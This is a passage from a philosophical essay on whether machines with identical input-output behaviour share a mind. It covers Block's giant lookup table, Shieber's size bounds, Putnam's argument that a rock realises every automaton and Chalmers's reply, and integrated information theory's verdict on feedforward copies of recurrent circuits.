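A finite canonical machine can still be very large. The lamp's tree shrinks so much because the lamp retains almost nothing about its past inputs. By contrast, suppose a device can repeat, on request, the last 100 binary digits it received. Any two different strings of 100 digits leave it with different residual behaviours, so its canonical machine has at least $2^{100}$ states, about $10^{30}$, even though 100 cells could store the digits. A good conversationalist also remembers much of what the other person has said, so merging equivalent histories would shrink Aunt Bertha's tree much less than the lamp's,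 and her state table would still be far too large to write down.

### How long a table could last

If there are $k$ possible inputs at each step, a history table for up to $n$ steps needs $1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^n$ rows. To estimate the size for conversation, Block started from the psychologist George Miller's figure of $10^{30}$ grammatical 20-word sentences and assumed, arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's test might use 100 sentences, which gives $10^{1500}$ strings.

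McDermott's count is larger because he allows the judge more freedom. A message can contain up to 500 characters, drawn from a set of 95, which gives about $10^{988}$ possible messages, nearly all of them gibberish. If the judge has to build each message mainly from 10,000 common words, about $10^{367}$ remain. For an interview of fifty exchanges, McDermott puts the tree at about $10^{17{,}500}$ nodes, though multiplying out his own figures gives $10^{18{,}350}$. By comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about $10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths, where the Planck length is the tiny scale at which ordinary notions of distance are expected to fail. The tree needs so much storage because of the rules for what to do at each node. Keeping track of one's place in it would take only about 7 kilobytes, enough for a number that picks out one of $10^{17{,}500}$ nodes.

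Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, turned the question round and asked how long a conversation would expose a table as large as the universe. In the 2007 paper he allows one bit of storage for each cubic Planck length. This gives $10^{184}$ bits, which he raises to $10^{200}$ to be safe. Because the size of the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, the length it can cover grows only with the logarithm of its size:

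$$\log_2 10^{200} \approx 670 \text{ bits}.$$

English carries about one bit of information per character, so the table could cover a conversation of only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. This estimate depends little on the physics. A universe that could hold $10^{1200}$ bits would extend the conversation to only about 800 words.

A small table could pass a test if it happened to contain just the questions the judge asks, so one successful conversation does not show that the machine could have handled the others. Shieber deals with this problem statistically. Suppose the judge picks test conversations at random from all the possible ones. If a machine can handle fewer than half of them, the probability that it succeeds in more than three quarters of $k$ tests is below $e^{-k/16}$, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for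 1,000. A machine that does this well almost certainly has a general capacity to handle such conversations, and no table that fits into the universe could have that capacity.

The follow-up, Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), refines the estimate with the formula

$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta},$$

where $r$ is the radius of the store in light-seconds, $\alpha$ is the number of bits in a ball one light-second in radius, and $\beta$ is the rate at which speech carries information, about 16.7 bits per second. For a store the size of the universe, $t$ is 36.6 seconds, and a store ten times as wide would add little more than half a second. An entry on the far side of the universe is useless anyway, because the answer could not arrive in time. If we count only the entries that light could reach during the conversation, the limit falls to about 27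 seconds. Work in quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area and not its volume, which brings the limit down to about 18 seconds. A ball of ordinary computer storage one mile in radius would last 5.6 seconds.

### Whether size matters to the argument

Block had already replied that his machine need only be logically possible. The view he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is. If it were true, nothing in any possible universe could have the capacity without being intelligent, so an imaginary counterexample refutes it as well as a real one would. If the view is instead meant as a scientific law, he says, it would be a law of psychology. The limits on storage come from physics, and we can imagine a world with different physics but the same human psychology, where his machine could exist.

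Block also suggested that the machine might be possible in our own universe, if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible and a tape of any length could fit inside a head. Shieber's argument is stronger here, because the limit based on surface area holds however finely matter divides. Block also proposed saving space with a smaller vocabulary, an Aunt Bertha who rambles, and a "bag of tricks" like Weizenbaum's. McDermott objects that using such tricks is just ordinary programming. If the machine stores the judge's name and inserts it when needed, one branch of the tree can serve for every name, but the machine is then no longer a pure history table. With enough such savings it might fit into a room, but we would then need a new argument that it is as stupid as a toaster.

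Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing a Turing Test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He addresses the practical worry that a machine which has just passed a proper test might be reciting from memory, and the size such a machine would need rules this out almost completely. The argument applies only to machines that memorise every conversation, so it would not rule out a compact machine that works in some other unintelligent way, if there can be one. Block sketched a candidate, a computer that predicts what a person would say by calculating the movements of all the particles in that person's body. He called it only "arguably" unintelligent, and Shieber reports that Block later thought the passage went too far.

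The boundary criterion differs from both because the theorem behind it holds for infinite tables as well as finite ones, so the size of the universe doesn't affect whether the criterion groups tables with circuits. A defender could restrict the criterion to systems that can physically exist. That would exclude the giant history table but not the small cases. Anyone can build the four-state parity machine, or add a loop that affects no output, and the difference still doesn't count under the criterion.

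The defender also can't simply add that a mind must be compact. Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence requires producing sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Shieber adopts a similar condition, that storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answered Dennett that the amended view places a condition on internal processing, which concedes his point. The same answer applies here, because the canonical machine is the same whether a compact circuit or an infinite table realises it. Shieber can rightly reply that behaviour, together with some physics, is good evidence of compactness, but using behaviour as evidence of internal structure doesn't support the claim that internal structure is irrelevant.

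Block's discussion of time limits raises a related problem for the idea of complete behaviour. He imagines a critic who says that people could in principle converse forever, if we ignore death, boredom and limited memory, whereas Block's machine could not. Block replies that to describe this ideal person, we have to say which mechanisms stay and which limits go. We might, for example, keep the mechanisms for language and give them unlimited memory, but that already assumes that those mechanisms are separate from memory. An actual person's complete behaviour includes producing no output after five hundred years of input. To define a more interesting function $B$ for human beings, we have to decide what to idealise away, and on Block's account that decision draws on a theory of people's internal mechanisms.

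### A table compiled from a mind

In his main objection, McDermott grants the giant table, whatever its size, but denies that it is obviously unintelligent. Suppose cognitive science one day produces a program that models Aunt Bertha accurately and has whatever mental states she has, leaving conscious experience aside. The program loops through reading the judge's message, working out a reply from a store of beliefs, and updating the store. Programmers routinely use software that rewrites a program to run faster without changing what it does. McDermott applies the same kind of rewriting on a vastly larger scale. He replaces the step that reads a message with a separate branch for each of the $10^{367}$ possible messages. Within a branch the message is known, so the rewriting software can work out the reply and the new beliefs in advance. It then does the same for the second message, the third,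 and so on to the end of the hour. The result is a list of instructions of the form "if the judge has said this, then this, print that", which is a history table. The store of beliefs has disappeared because the list already includes every effect the store could have had.

McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent. Since its behaviour never changed and he sees no plausible place to draw the line, he concludes that we have no right to dismiss the table. The argument undermines the quick verdict about toasters, since a table with this origin might preserve a good deal about the program it came from. But it gives less support to the claim that the table is intelligent, because many small steps can together remove something that no single step removes. Here they remove the work of getting from a message and a set of beliefs to a reply. If intelligence lies in that work,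 as Block believes, the final table lacks it.

The rewriting also causes trouble for one of McDermott's own conditions. He rules out a table written by a team of actors because the judge would then be talking to the actors through a recording. He accepts the rewriting software because he considers its operations mindless. But once the message and the beliefs are known, working out the reply in advance seems to amount to running Aunt Bertha's program on them. If running the program involves mental states, the software produces those states once for every branch as it compiles the table. The finished table would again be a recording of earlier thinking, which leads back to the question Block and McDermott began with, whether such a recording thinks.

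## Putnam's collapse into behaviourism and Chalmers's states with parts (1988 to 1996)

Block and McDermott disagree about whether the giant table thinks, but both assume that it differs internally from the program it replaces. In 1988 Putnam published an argument that challenges this assumption for anyone who describes a system's internal structure with a machine table. The argument is a short appendix to *Representation and Reality*, a book that the London Review of Books expected people to read mostly as a denunciation of functionalism, a view Putnam himself had named.

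### A rock that runs every automaton

Putnam's theorem is that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. An open system is one its surroundings can affect, as light and gravity affect a rock. The automata in the theorem have no inputs or outputs, only a finite set of states and a rule that fixes which state follows each. Putnam does not define "realises", but on Chalmers's reconstruction in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), it requires that we can match the system's physical states with the automaton's states so that the physical transitions mirror the formal ones.

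The proof relies on the principle that an ordinary system never returns to exactly the same total physical state, because radiation from some natural clock is always reaching it. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Let $s_1$ be the set of all total states that it passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the set for the second minute, and so on. No total state recurs, so the seven sets do not overlap. Putnam chooses an automaton that alternates between A and B. He counts the rock as being in A whenever it is in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and as being in B the rest of the time. The same rock can also run a traffic light:

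| Minute starting | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | $s_6$ | $s_7$ |
| Alternating automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Traffic light | red | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |

The same method works for any other automaton, since we can match any run to the rock's states. Shagrir reports in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that Ian Hinckfuss had already suggested in the 1970s that a pail of water in the sun could realise the functional organisation of a person. In 1992 John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor. If realising the right automaton is enough for having a mind, then rocks, pails and walls have minds.

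Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" is not a proper physical state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that ordinary computers also realise one computational state through many different electrical signals in different places. A critic would have to explain why some such groupings are acceptable and others are not.

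### From functionalism to behaviourism

Putnam accepts that the theorem does not simply carry over to automata with inputs and outputs. Shagrir explains that whether it does depends on how we identify the inputs and outputs. If anything with the right formal role can count as an input or output, then events at the rock's surface qualify, and the rock again realises every automaton. If inputs and outputs must be of a particular physical or biological kind, the rock is ruled out. But Putnam argues that anything with the right inputs and outputs then realises every automaton that has that behaviour, whatever the automaton's internal states.

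The parity lamp shows how this works. Its circuit keeps track only of the 1s, while the four-state parity machine also keeps track of the 0s. Suppose the circuit receives 01101. Let $s_0$ be its total physical state at the start, and let $s_1$ to $s_5$ be its total physical states after each successive digit.

| Digit received | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit's total state | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ |
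| Content of its cell | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four-state machine | a | b | d | b | a | c |
| Output | even | even | odd | even | even | odd |

If we count $s_0$ and $s_4$ as a, $s_1$ and $s_3$ as b, $s_2$ as d and $s_5$ as c, the circuit passes through the right states and gives the right outputs. It has then realised the four-state machine in Putnam's sense, although no part of it keeps track of the 0s.

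Putnam concludes that "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!" He argues that someone who rejects the boundary criterion and insists on the full machine table still can't tell machines with the same behaviour apart in the physical world, because the same systems satisfy all the tables.

However, he claims more than his construction shows. He says that having mental states would amount to having "certain behavior dispositions", and a disposition covers inputs that never arrive. The mapping above covers only one run, so it doesn't specify what state the circuit would have been in if the third digit had been a 0.

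### Transitions that would have happened

Chalmers replies that a system realises an automaton only if it would make the right transition whenever it was in the relevant state, however it got there. The rock fails this test even for the transitions it does make, because slightly different surroundings might have pushed it into a state outside the mapping. Putnam had argued that a mathematically omniscient being could work out each later state from the earlier one, but he also let this being know the rock's surroundings throughout the later period. Chalmers objects that this is nearly the same as telling it the later state.

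The rock also lacks the transitions that the run did not use. If the automaton has a rule that C leads to D, and neither state occurs between 12:00 and 12:07, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule. Putnam has matched the rock with a trace, the list of states from one run, not with the automaton. A videotape of someone's life could reproduce such a trace.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes the weaker claim that every open system realises the trace of an automaton over a finite time. This would still be troubling if consciousness depended only on what a system actually does. Tim Maudlin had pressed that possibility in 1989 with an imagined machine called Olympia.

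According to Sprevak, Chalmers at first shared the common view that the counterfactual requirement was enough by itself to block Putnam's argument. In the 1996 paper Chalmers showed that it isn't. Suppose that a system contains a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Write $[i, j]$ for clock state $i$ and dial setting $j$. With the dial at 1, the system moves through $[1,1]$, $[2,1]$, $[3,1]$ and so on, and we match these states with a run of the automaton. If the run misses some state P, we match $[1,2]$ with P and $[2,2]$ with whatever follows P, and we carry on with further settings until every state has a match. Each transition now holds counterfactually, provided that the clock never runs out of states, so a wristwatch and some marks on a rock would almost meet the requirement.

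Chalmers traces the problem to the use of automata without inputs. Each state of such an automaton has only one possible successor, so a run can only follow a single sequence of states until it enters a cycle. Inputs allow branching, and the clock then fails to implement the automaton because it advances in the same way whatever the input.

But an input memory brings the problem back. This is a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a tape recorder might. Suppose we add one to the lamp circuit. We can then match each physical state that contains a recording of an input history with the state the four-state machine would reach after that history. After 01, the match is d. If a 1 follows, the recording becomes 011 and the match is b. If a 0 follows, it becomes 010 and the match is c. Every transition is correct, including those for inputs that never arrive.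 A dial can supply any states that no history reaches.

Any system with the right complete input-output behaviour, an input memory and a dial realises every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers imagines two people who behave alike and each carry a video camera and a dial. A functionalist who relies on automata of this kind must say the two are mentally alike. He also compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that outputs zero while computing whether its input is prime. If the first machine is given an input memory and a dial, it realises the same automaton as the second.

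The position of a history table's pointer is an input memory. An infinite history table with a dial therefore realises every automaton that shares its behaviour, including any finite-state description of the program it was compiled from. Chalmers is less sure about finite tables, because their transitions fail at the last row, but he asks whether a human with a finite lifetime is any better off.

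A further argument in the same paper needs no gadgets. Suppose a system realises two automata, each sufficient for its behaviour, and the larger realises the smaller. The system plausibly owes its cognitive properties to the smaller one, since the larger adds only implementation details. But finite automata with the same complete behaviour all realise the same canonical machine. Two systems with the same behaviour would then owe their cognitive properties to the same machine, and functionalism would again become behaviourism. Chalmers says a functionalist must either reject the principle about smaller automata or deny that finite-state automata are the basis of cognition.

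### States with parts

Chalmers proposes using a different kind of automaton. In the automata discussed so far, a state is a single label without parts. In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a vector $[S^1, \dots, S^n]$ of components, each with its own value, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. The rules give each component's next value as a function of the present values and the input. To realise the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and its transitions must follow the rules even when the components' values vary independently.

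A two-bit counter shows how much this adds. The counter has no inputs and runs through 00, 01, 10 and 11 before returning to 00. If each state has a single label, the counter is just the cycle A → B → C → D → A. If each state is instead a vector $[x, y]$, the counter follows two rules: $y$ flips at every step, and $x$ flips only if $y$ was 1.

A wheel with four stops that clicks forward once per step realises the single-label version but not the vector version. We could define $x$ as 1 at the third and fourth stops and $y$ as 1 at the second and fourth, but both values would describe the position of the same wheel, so they would not belong to separate regions.

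Now suppose there are two wheels, one for each bit. The stops of the $x$ wheel have the values 0, 0, 1, 1, and those of the $y$ wheel have the values 0, 1, 0, 1. If both wheels start at their first stop and click forward together, they show 00, 01, 10 and 11, as a counter should. But if someone moves the $y$ wheel one stop ahead before they start, the wheels show 01, so the next reading should be 10. Instead, the $x$ wheel moves to its second stop and the $y$ wheel to its third, and they show 00. The rule for $x$ fails in eight of the wheels' sixteen joint positions because the $y$ wheel has no effect on the $x$ wheel, whereas in a real counter $y$ has to affect $x$.

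A combinatorial-state automaton can therefore specify which parts affect which, as a wiring diagram does. It also helps describe a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed but still has a mind, which is awkward to do with inputs and outputs. Chalmers suggests moving the boundary inward, so that stimulation of the optic nerve counts as an input. Alternatively, we can describe the person's brain as a combinatorial-state automaton with no inputs or outputs, because the interactions between its parts are enough to make it hard to realise.

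Switching to automata whose states are vectors does not answer the argument about smaller automata. Any system that realises the vector version of the counter also realises the single-label version, and in general a system with the right parts also realises the canonical machine for its behaviour. If the arrangement of the parts is only a detail of implementation, functionalism again reduces to behaviourism. Vectors let a functionalist say precisely what kind of organisation matters, but the claim that it matters needs separate support.

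### Contrived systems that still qualify

Chalmers found that some absurd systems also satisfy his definition. In one such system, each component stores at every step the full contents of all the components, together with the new input. Its contents then identify the whole preceding state, so we can assign values to the contents that make every transition correct, even if someone recombines the components. Giving each component only its own recording of the inputs is not generally enough. A component's next value usually depends on the other components, and its own recording contains nothing about them, so the system fails in the same way as the two wheels.

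With three components, the stored contents triple at every step, so after 100 steps they are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long as at the start. A brain would need far more than three components, so a system that imitated one in this way would outgrow the universe before it had imitated even one second of the brain's activity. Like Block's table, such a system is physically impossible but logically possible.

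Chalmers thinks that such a system should not count even as a logical possibility. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring that the states be causally relevant to what the system does, but says it is not obvious how to spell out either condition. Shagrir reports that Chalmers, in a later reply to critics, required the input memory and the dial to be causally connected to the outputs, which would exclude the camera in the pocket. But Chalmers had already seen a difficulty with causal relevance. The prime-tester always outputs zero, so its calculations don't affect its output either, and neither does the parity machine's record of the 0s affect that machine's output. Counting only states that affect outputs would also restore part of the boundary criterion.

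Sprevak argues that writing states as vectors does nothing to block Putnam's argument, because any vector can be turned into a single number without losing information by using its values as powers of primes. With $2^x 3^y$, the counter's states become 1, 3, 2 and 6. Only the condition that the components correspond to independent parts of the system blocks the argument. Sprevak thinks this condition should not require separate regions, because a device can carry several components in the same place on different frequencies, as radio does. Chalmers himself mentions computers that move data around in memory while they run.

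According to Sprevak, separate regions are not sufficient either. He takes several neighbouring regions of an ordinary object and notes that each is an open system, so by Putnam's theorem each realises any automaton. He then treats events at their shared borders as the inputs and outputs through which the components affect one another. Sprevak says it is "not hard" to make the transitions hold counterfactually, but he doesn't give the construction. The two wheels failed at this step, and Chalmers argues that any system that passes it without being built for the purpose must grow explosively. Shagrir, writing ten years later, thinks Chalmers has gone a long way towards blocking the strong results, and knows of no modified proof that rocks realise every automaton under the stricter conditions.

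There is still no agreed definition of realisation. Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, lists causal, mechanistic, representational and several other proposed conditions, and finds none clearly best. He suggests that we can accept this, because a physical system realises a computation only relative to some way of regarding it, just as a pile of cards can be counted as fifty-two cards or one pack. This may suit a scientist who has already chosen what to study, but it is less helpful for consciousness if we think that whether a system has experiences cannot depend on how someone else regards it. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, therefore require that any computational property relevant to consciousness belong to the system independently of an observer's labels.

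### Organisational invariance

Chalmers's theory of consciousness uses organisation of the kind that vectors can describe. His principle of organisational invariance, from *The Conscious Mind* (1996), is that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have qualitatively identical experiences. He supports it with the "dancing qualia" thought experiment, which involves switching between a brain circuit and a functional duplicate. Ma and Kanai note that the principle requires the systems to share both a machine table and the pattern of causes among their internal states.

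Chalmers calls this pattern the system's causal topology. It leaves out what the parts are made of and how the connections between them work. Shagrir lists changes that preserve it, such as moving or stretching the system, or replacing a neuron with a silicon chip that responds to its inputs in the same way. Digestion does not survive such changes, since a metal stomach with the right causal pattern would not digest anything, but according to Chalmers, experience does survive them.

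The replacement rule requires the replaced parts to be "sufficiently small". Each new part only has to match the input-output behaviour of the old one, so the rule applies something like the boundary criterion to each part separately. If a part could be as large as the whole brain, any device with the same complete behaviour would qualify, and the principle would become input-output functionalism. With parts the size of neurons, the principle covers a brain made of chips but not a lookup table that behaves like that brain. This doesn't show that the table has no experience, or a different one, because the principle applies only to systems with the same organisation.

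## Recurrent systems and their feedforward copies (2014 to 2023)

A lookup table has so little in common with a brain that comparing them may seem unfair. A feedforward copy of a recurrent system is more like its original. It can use the same kinds of gates and cells and perform the same calculation at each step, but it has no loops, and in IIT that alone reduces its score to zero.

### Why a system without feedback scores zero

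Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, use two simple light detectors to explain why feedforward systems score zero. In one, a detector D responds to light and passes its state to an output element O. In the other, D passes its state to a memory element P, which feeds back to D and makes it more sensitive to the next light. The pair D and P scores 1 on Φ, the measure of integration in this version of IIT (3.0), which makes it minimally conscious according to the theory. The pair D and O scores zero because nothing in the pair affects D, and O affects nothing in the pair.

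The same is true of larger feedforward networks. IIT requires every part of a conscious system to have both causes and effects within the system. The input layer has no causes within the network and the output layer has no effects there, so neither can be part of a conscious system. If we exclude them, the new outermost layers fail for the same reason, and this continues until no layers are left.

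Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which a journal published in 2023, derive the zero from a formula. They divide a system into parts, cut the connections between the parts in one direction, and replace the missing signals with random noise. For a cut $\theta$, the loss on the effect side is

$$\varphi_e(\theta) = p \log_2 \frac{p}{p^{\theta}},$$

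where $p$ is the probability that the present state leads to a particular next state, the one over which the system has most power, and $p^\theta$ is the same probability after the cut. They calculate a similar loss for causes and take the smaller of the two. The system's score is the loss at its weakest point, after an adjustment for the number of connections that each cut severs.

Suppose two units copy each other. Cutting one connection replaces its signal with noise, which lowers $p$ from 1 to ½, a loss of 1 bit. In a feedforward chain, no signals run from later units to earlier ones, so we can choose a cut in that direction without changing anything. Then $p^\theta = p$ and the loss is $p \log_2 1 = 0$. A system can score above zero only if every unit can affect every other, directly or through intermediate units.

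IIT cuts a system in one direction because it takes experience to be unified. On this view, something that affects the rest of a system but cannot be affected by it is not part of the whole. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification of Causal Structure Theories for Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, reply that one can accept that experience is unified and still doubt that physical feedback unifies it. IIT also differs from recurrent processing theory, which requires signals to actually return. According to Oizumi and colleagues, a system could be conscious with all its elements inactive, as long as they were able to affect one another.

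### A cell for every time step

Oizumi and colleagues also built a feedforward copy of a small recurrent network whose Φ was 0.76. They passed the state of each element down a chain of nodes, one for each past time step, so that later layers could combine old states without feedback. The copy gives the same outputs as the original for at least four steps, which covers $9^4 = 6{,}561$ input sequences. Its extra layers would delay the output, so they assumed that some of its transitions run faster than those of the original.

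The parity circuit has a copy that needs no extra speed. The circuit's gate is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To unfold the circuit over $T$ steps, we take $T$ cells, each with its own XOR gate, and set them all to 0. Every new digit goes to all the gates at once, and each gate combines it with what the *previous* cell held one step earlier, instead of with the content of its own cell:

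$$c_k(t) = c_{k-1}(t-1) \oplus i(t), \qquad c_0 = 0.$$

Here $\oplus$ stands for XOR, $i(t)$ is the digit that arrives at step $t$, and $c_k(t)$ is the content of cell $k$ after that step. The lamp shows the last cell. No cell affects itself or any earlier cell, so the wiring has no loops. With three cells and the stream 1101, the copy runs as follows:

| Digit received | none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
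| Cell 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 3, shown by the lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original circuit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The copy gives the correct output for the first three digits but fails at the fourth. The nth cell in the chain holds the parity of only the last n digits, so by then the third cell's parity no longer includes the first 1.

The same method works for any recurrent network that runs in discrete steps. We make $T$ copies of the whole network and put them all in the network's starting state. Each copy then computes its next state from the current state of the copy before it. The number of parts grows in proportion to $T$, whereas the number of entries in a history table grows exponentially.

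### After the last step

A copy's horizon is the number of steps for which it matches the original. Under the boundary criterion, the copy's behaviour beyond its horizon also helps determine which machine it is.

If the chain keeps running, the lamp shows the parity of the last $T$ digits. Each new digit replaces the oldest, so any difference between two sequences of $T$ digits eventually affects the lamp under some continuation. The chain's canonical machine therefore has $2^T$ states, or 1,024 for a horizon of ten digits.

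We could instead make the lamp go blank when the horizon ends. This takes a second chain, which moves a marker one cell per digit and disconnects the lamp when the marker leaves the last cell. The copy then has the same canonical machine as a history table that goes blank at the same point. That machine has $2T + 2$ states for a horizon of $T$ digits, or 22 for ten digits. The original circuit's canonical machine has two.

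So a finite unfolding is not equivalent to the parity circuit over unlimited inputs, and the boundary criterion separates them, grouping the loop-free copy with the table. A supporter of IIT would want the same grouping, but the criterion produces it because of how the systems behave at the eleventh digit. If the recurrent circuit also broke down at that point, the criterion would group them differently.

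Another option is to leave the behaviour beyond the horizon unspecified and look for the smallest machine that fits what comes before. For a horizon of one digit, the lamp has to be off at the start, off after a 0 and on after a 1. Two states are enough. The requirements fix both transitions from the "off" state, but they say nothing about the transitions from the "on" state, so there are $2 \times 2 = 4$ machines that fit:

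| If the lamp is on and a 0 arrives | If the lamp is on and a 1 arrives | When the lamp is on |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on | Goes off | The number of 1s is odd |
| Stays on | Stays on | At least one 1 has arrived |
| Goes off | Stays on | The latest digit is 1 |
| Goes off | Goes off | A 1 has just arrived while the lamp was off |

These machines are equally small, and no renaming of states turns one into another. The earlier proof that the smallest machine is unique fails here because histories no longer fall into separate groups. The history 00 lies beyond the horizon, so no requirement distinguishes it from the empty history or from the history 1. We could merge 00 with either one, but we cannot merge all three because the empty history and 1 have different outputs.

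With a horizon of two digits, the lamp also has to stay on after 10 and go off after 11, and only the parity machine remains. The limit of $r + s - 2$ for comparing two machines implies that if the canonical machine has $n$ states, any rival of the same size or smaller that agrees with it for $2n - 2$ steps agrees with it forever. The smallest machine that fits is therefore unique again once the horizon is at least $2n - 2$ steps.

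Someone could therefore assign the finite copy to the two-state parity machine, but this ignores what the copy does later and relies on a preference for small machines that is not part of the boundary criterion. The guarantee may also require a very long horizon. The device that can repeat its last 100 digits has at least $2^{100}$ states, so the guarantee requires a horizon of at least $2^{101} - 2$ steps.

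### Copies by approximation

Doerig and colleagues rely on the more general result that finite feedforward networks, like recurrent ones, can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. We can therefore conclude that a recurrent system has a feedforward counterpart without knowing how the system works, though the counterpart will often need many more neurons.

Their argument requires a feedforward system with the *same* input-output function, which is more than an approximation provides. The boundary criterion has no margin of error, so two devices whose output voltages differ by a millionth of a volt count as different machines. For a lamp, this gap is easy to close if the network's output is always within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, because a final threshold can turn it into exactly "off" or "on". The horizon is harder to remove because the approximation theorem for feedforward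 networks covers functions of a fixed number of inputs, so a network that receives a stream still has to store past inputs somewhere.

Doerig and colleagues describe a feedforward model of a global workspace. Two feedforward networks process input from different senses and send their results to a third, which serves as the workspace. Each layer of the workspace copies its contents to the next, so the information stays available and other networks can read it at any layer. The model works as a workspace for as many steps as the third network has layers.

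They also point out that both feedforward and recurrent networks have played Atari video games at a superhuman level. This is weaker evidence than the mathematics, because two networks can reach similar scores while making different moves.

Doerig and colleagues can also add loops to a system without changing what it computes. Suppose a feedforward network computes $F$ in two stages, $f_\alpha$ and then $f_\beta$. Between the stages they insert a recurrent device with a high φ that computes some reversible function $g$, followed by a feedforward network that undoes it:

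$$f_\beta \circ g^{-1} \circ g \circ f_\alpha = f_\beta \circ f_\alpha = F.$$

The outputs remain the same, apart from any delay, but the system now contains a device whose φ can be as high as we like. Unfolding lowers φ to zero and inserting this device raises it, so input-output behaviour sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on φ.

### The tollbooth

Hanson and Walker construct a copy that matches the original over streams of any length. Their example is an electronic tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters and then starts again. Its controller needs eight states, A to H, to keep count of the coins, and three bits are enough to store them. They build the controller twice, with different codes for the same states:

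| State | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 000 | 110 | 010 | 101 | 111 | 011 | 001 | 100 |
| Nested code | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |

With the random code, the next value of the first bit depends on all three bits, and the first bit affects the others, so the circuit has feedback. Its Φ is above zero in every state.

To find the nested code, Hanson and Walker look for groups of states that move together. Each coin takes A, C, E and G to states in the group B, D, F and H, and the next coin takes them back. The first bit records which group the controller is in, so it can be updated without information from the other bits. They then split each group into two pairs that also move together (A and E, C and G, B and F, D and H). The second bit records which pair within the group the controller is in, and the third bit records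 which state within the pair.

The resulting rules are those of an ordinary binary counter, like Chalmers's but with three bits instead of two. The first bit flips with every coin, the second flips if the first was 1, and the third flips if the first two were both 1. No bit affects an earlier one, and Φ is zero in every state. Both controllers have three bits and eight states, so the difference in Φ is not due to size.

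Hanson and Walker call this arrangement a cascade. Their earlier paper, *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), explains that the Krohn–Rhodes theorem from automata theory guarantees that every finite automaton has a cascade that reproduces it. The cascade is usually larger than the original, and only some state diagrams allow one of the same size.

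The earlier paper gives a smaller example, in which an AND gate and an OR gate that feed into each other become a COPY gate and an OR gate in a cascade. But Hanson (2021), in *Falsification of the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, found that ties under the rules of IIT 3.0 allow 83 values of Φ for the original pair of gates, including zero. The tollbooth with feedback is a safer example, because all of its 344 permitted values are above zero. IIT 4.0 adds rules for resolving such ties.

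A cascade can contain feedback, because Hanson and Walker allow each component to take input from itself as well as from earlier components. A bit can only flip if its next value depends on its present one, so a wiring diagram of the nested controller has an arrow from every bit back to itself. This makes the controller recurrent by the definition used for the lamp devices. As with parity, any finite circuit that does the tollbooth's job forever must contain a loop, because two tollbooths that start at different counts will never reach the same count if they receive the same coins. The original parity circuit is already a cascade if we treat its cell and gate as one component.

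The cascade's Φ is zero because Hanson and Walker treat each flip-flop, the device that stores a bit, as a single unit. But a flip-flop typically consists of several gates that feed back into one another, so the cascade removes the loops between flip-flops and keeps the loops within them. Albantakis and colleagues say that IIT should in principle consider units of every size and use those that give the system the highest φ. A score of zero for three flip-flops therefore does not show that the gates inside them would also score zero.

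### What the argument loses

No finite circuit without a loop can match the parity lamp forever. The second step of the main argument, that a recurrent system and its feedforward copy can have the same complete behaviour, allowed for this by letting the copy grow without limit. An infinite chain of XOR gates has no last cell to connect to the lamp, but a travelling marker can connect the lamp to cell 1 after the first digit, cell 2 after the second, and so on. This chain gives the right answer after every finite stream, and its canonical machine has two states. Nobody can build such a chain, so the argument is no longer about machines that could exist. As with Block's table, that matters little if the aim is to find out what a criterion of sameness implies.

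A long but finite horizon is closer to real systems. An 80-year life lasts about $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ milliseconds. Suppose, very crudely, that a brain is a network with one unit for each of its 86 billion neurons (Tononi and Koch 2014, *Consciousness*), and that it updates once per millisecond. A copy that lasted a lifetime would need about $2 \times 10^{23}$ units, roughly the number of atoms in four grams of carbon. No engineer could come close to building this, but Shieber's conversational table would be larger than the universe before it covered even a minute of conversation. His argument from size therefore has much less force against unfolded copies than against tables.

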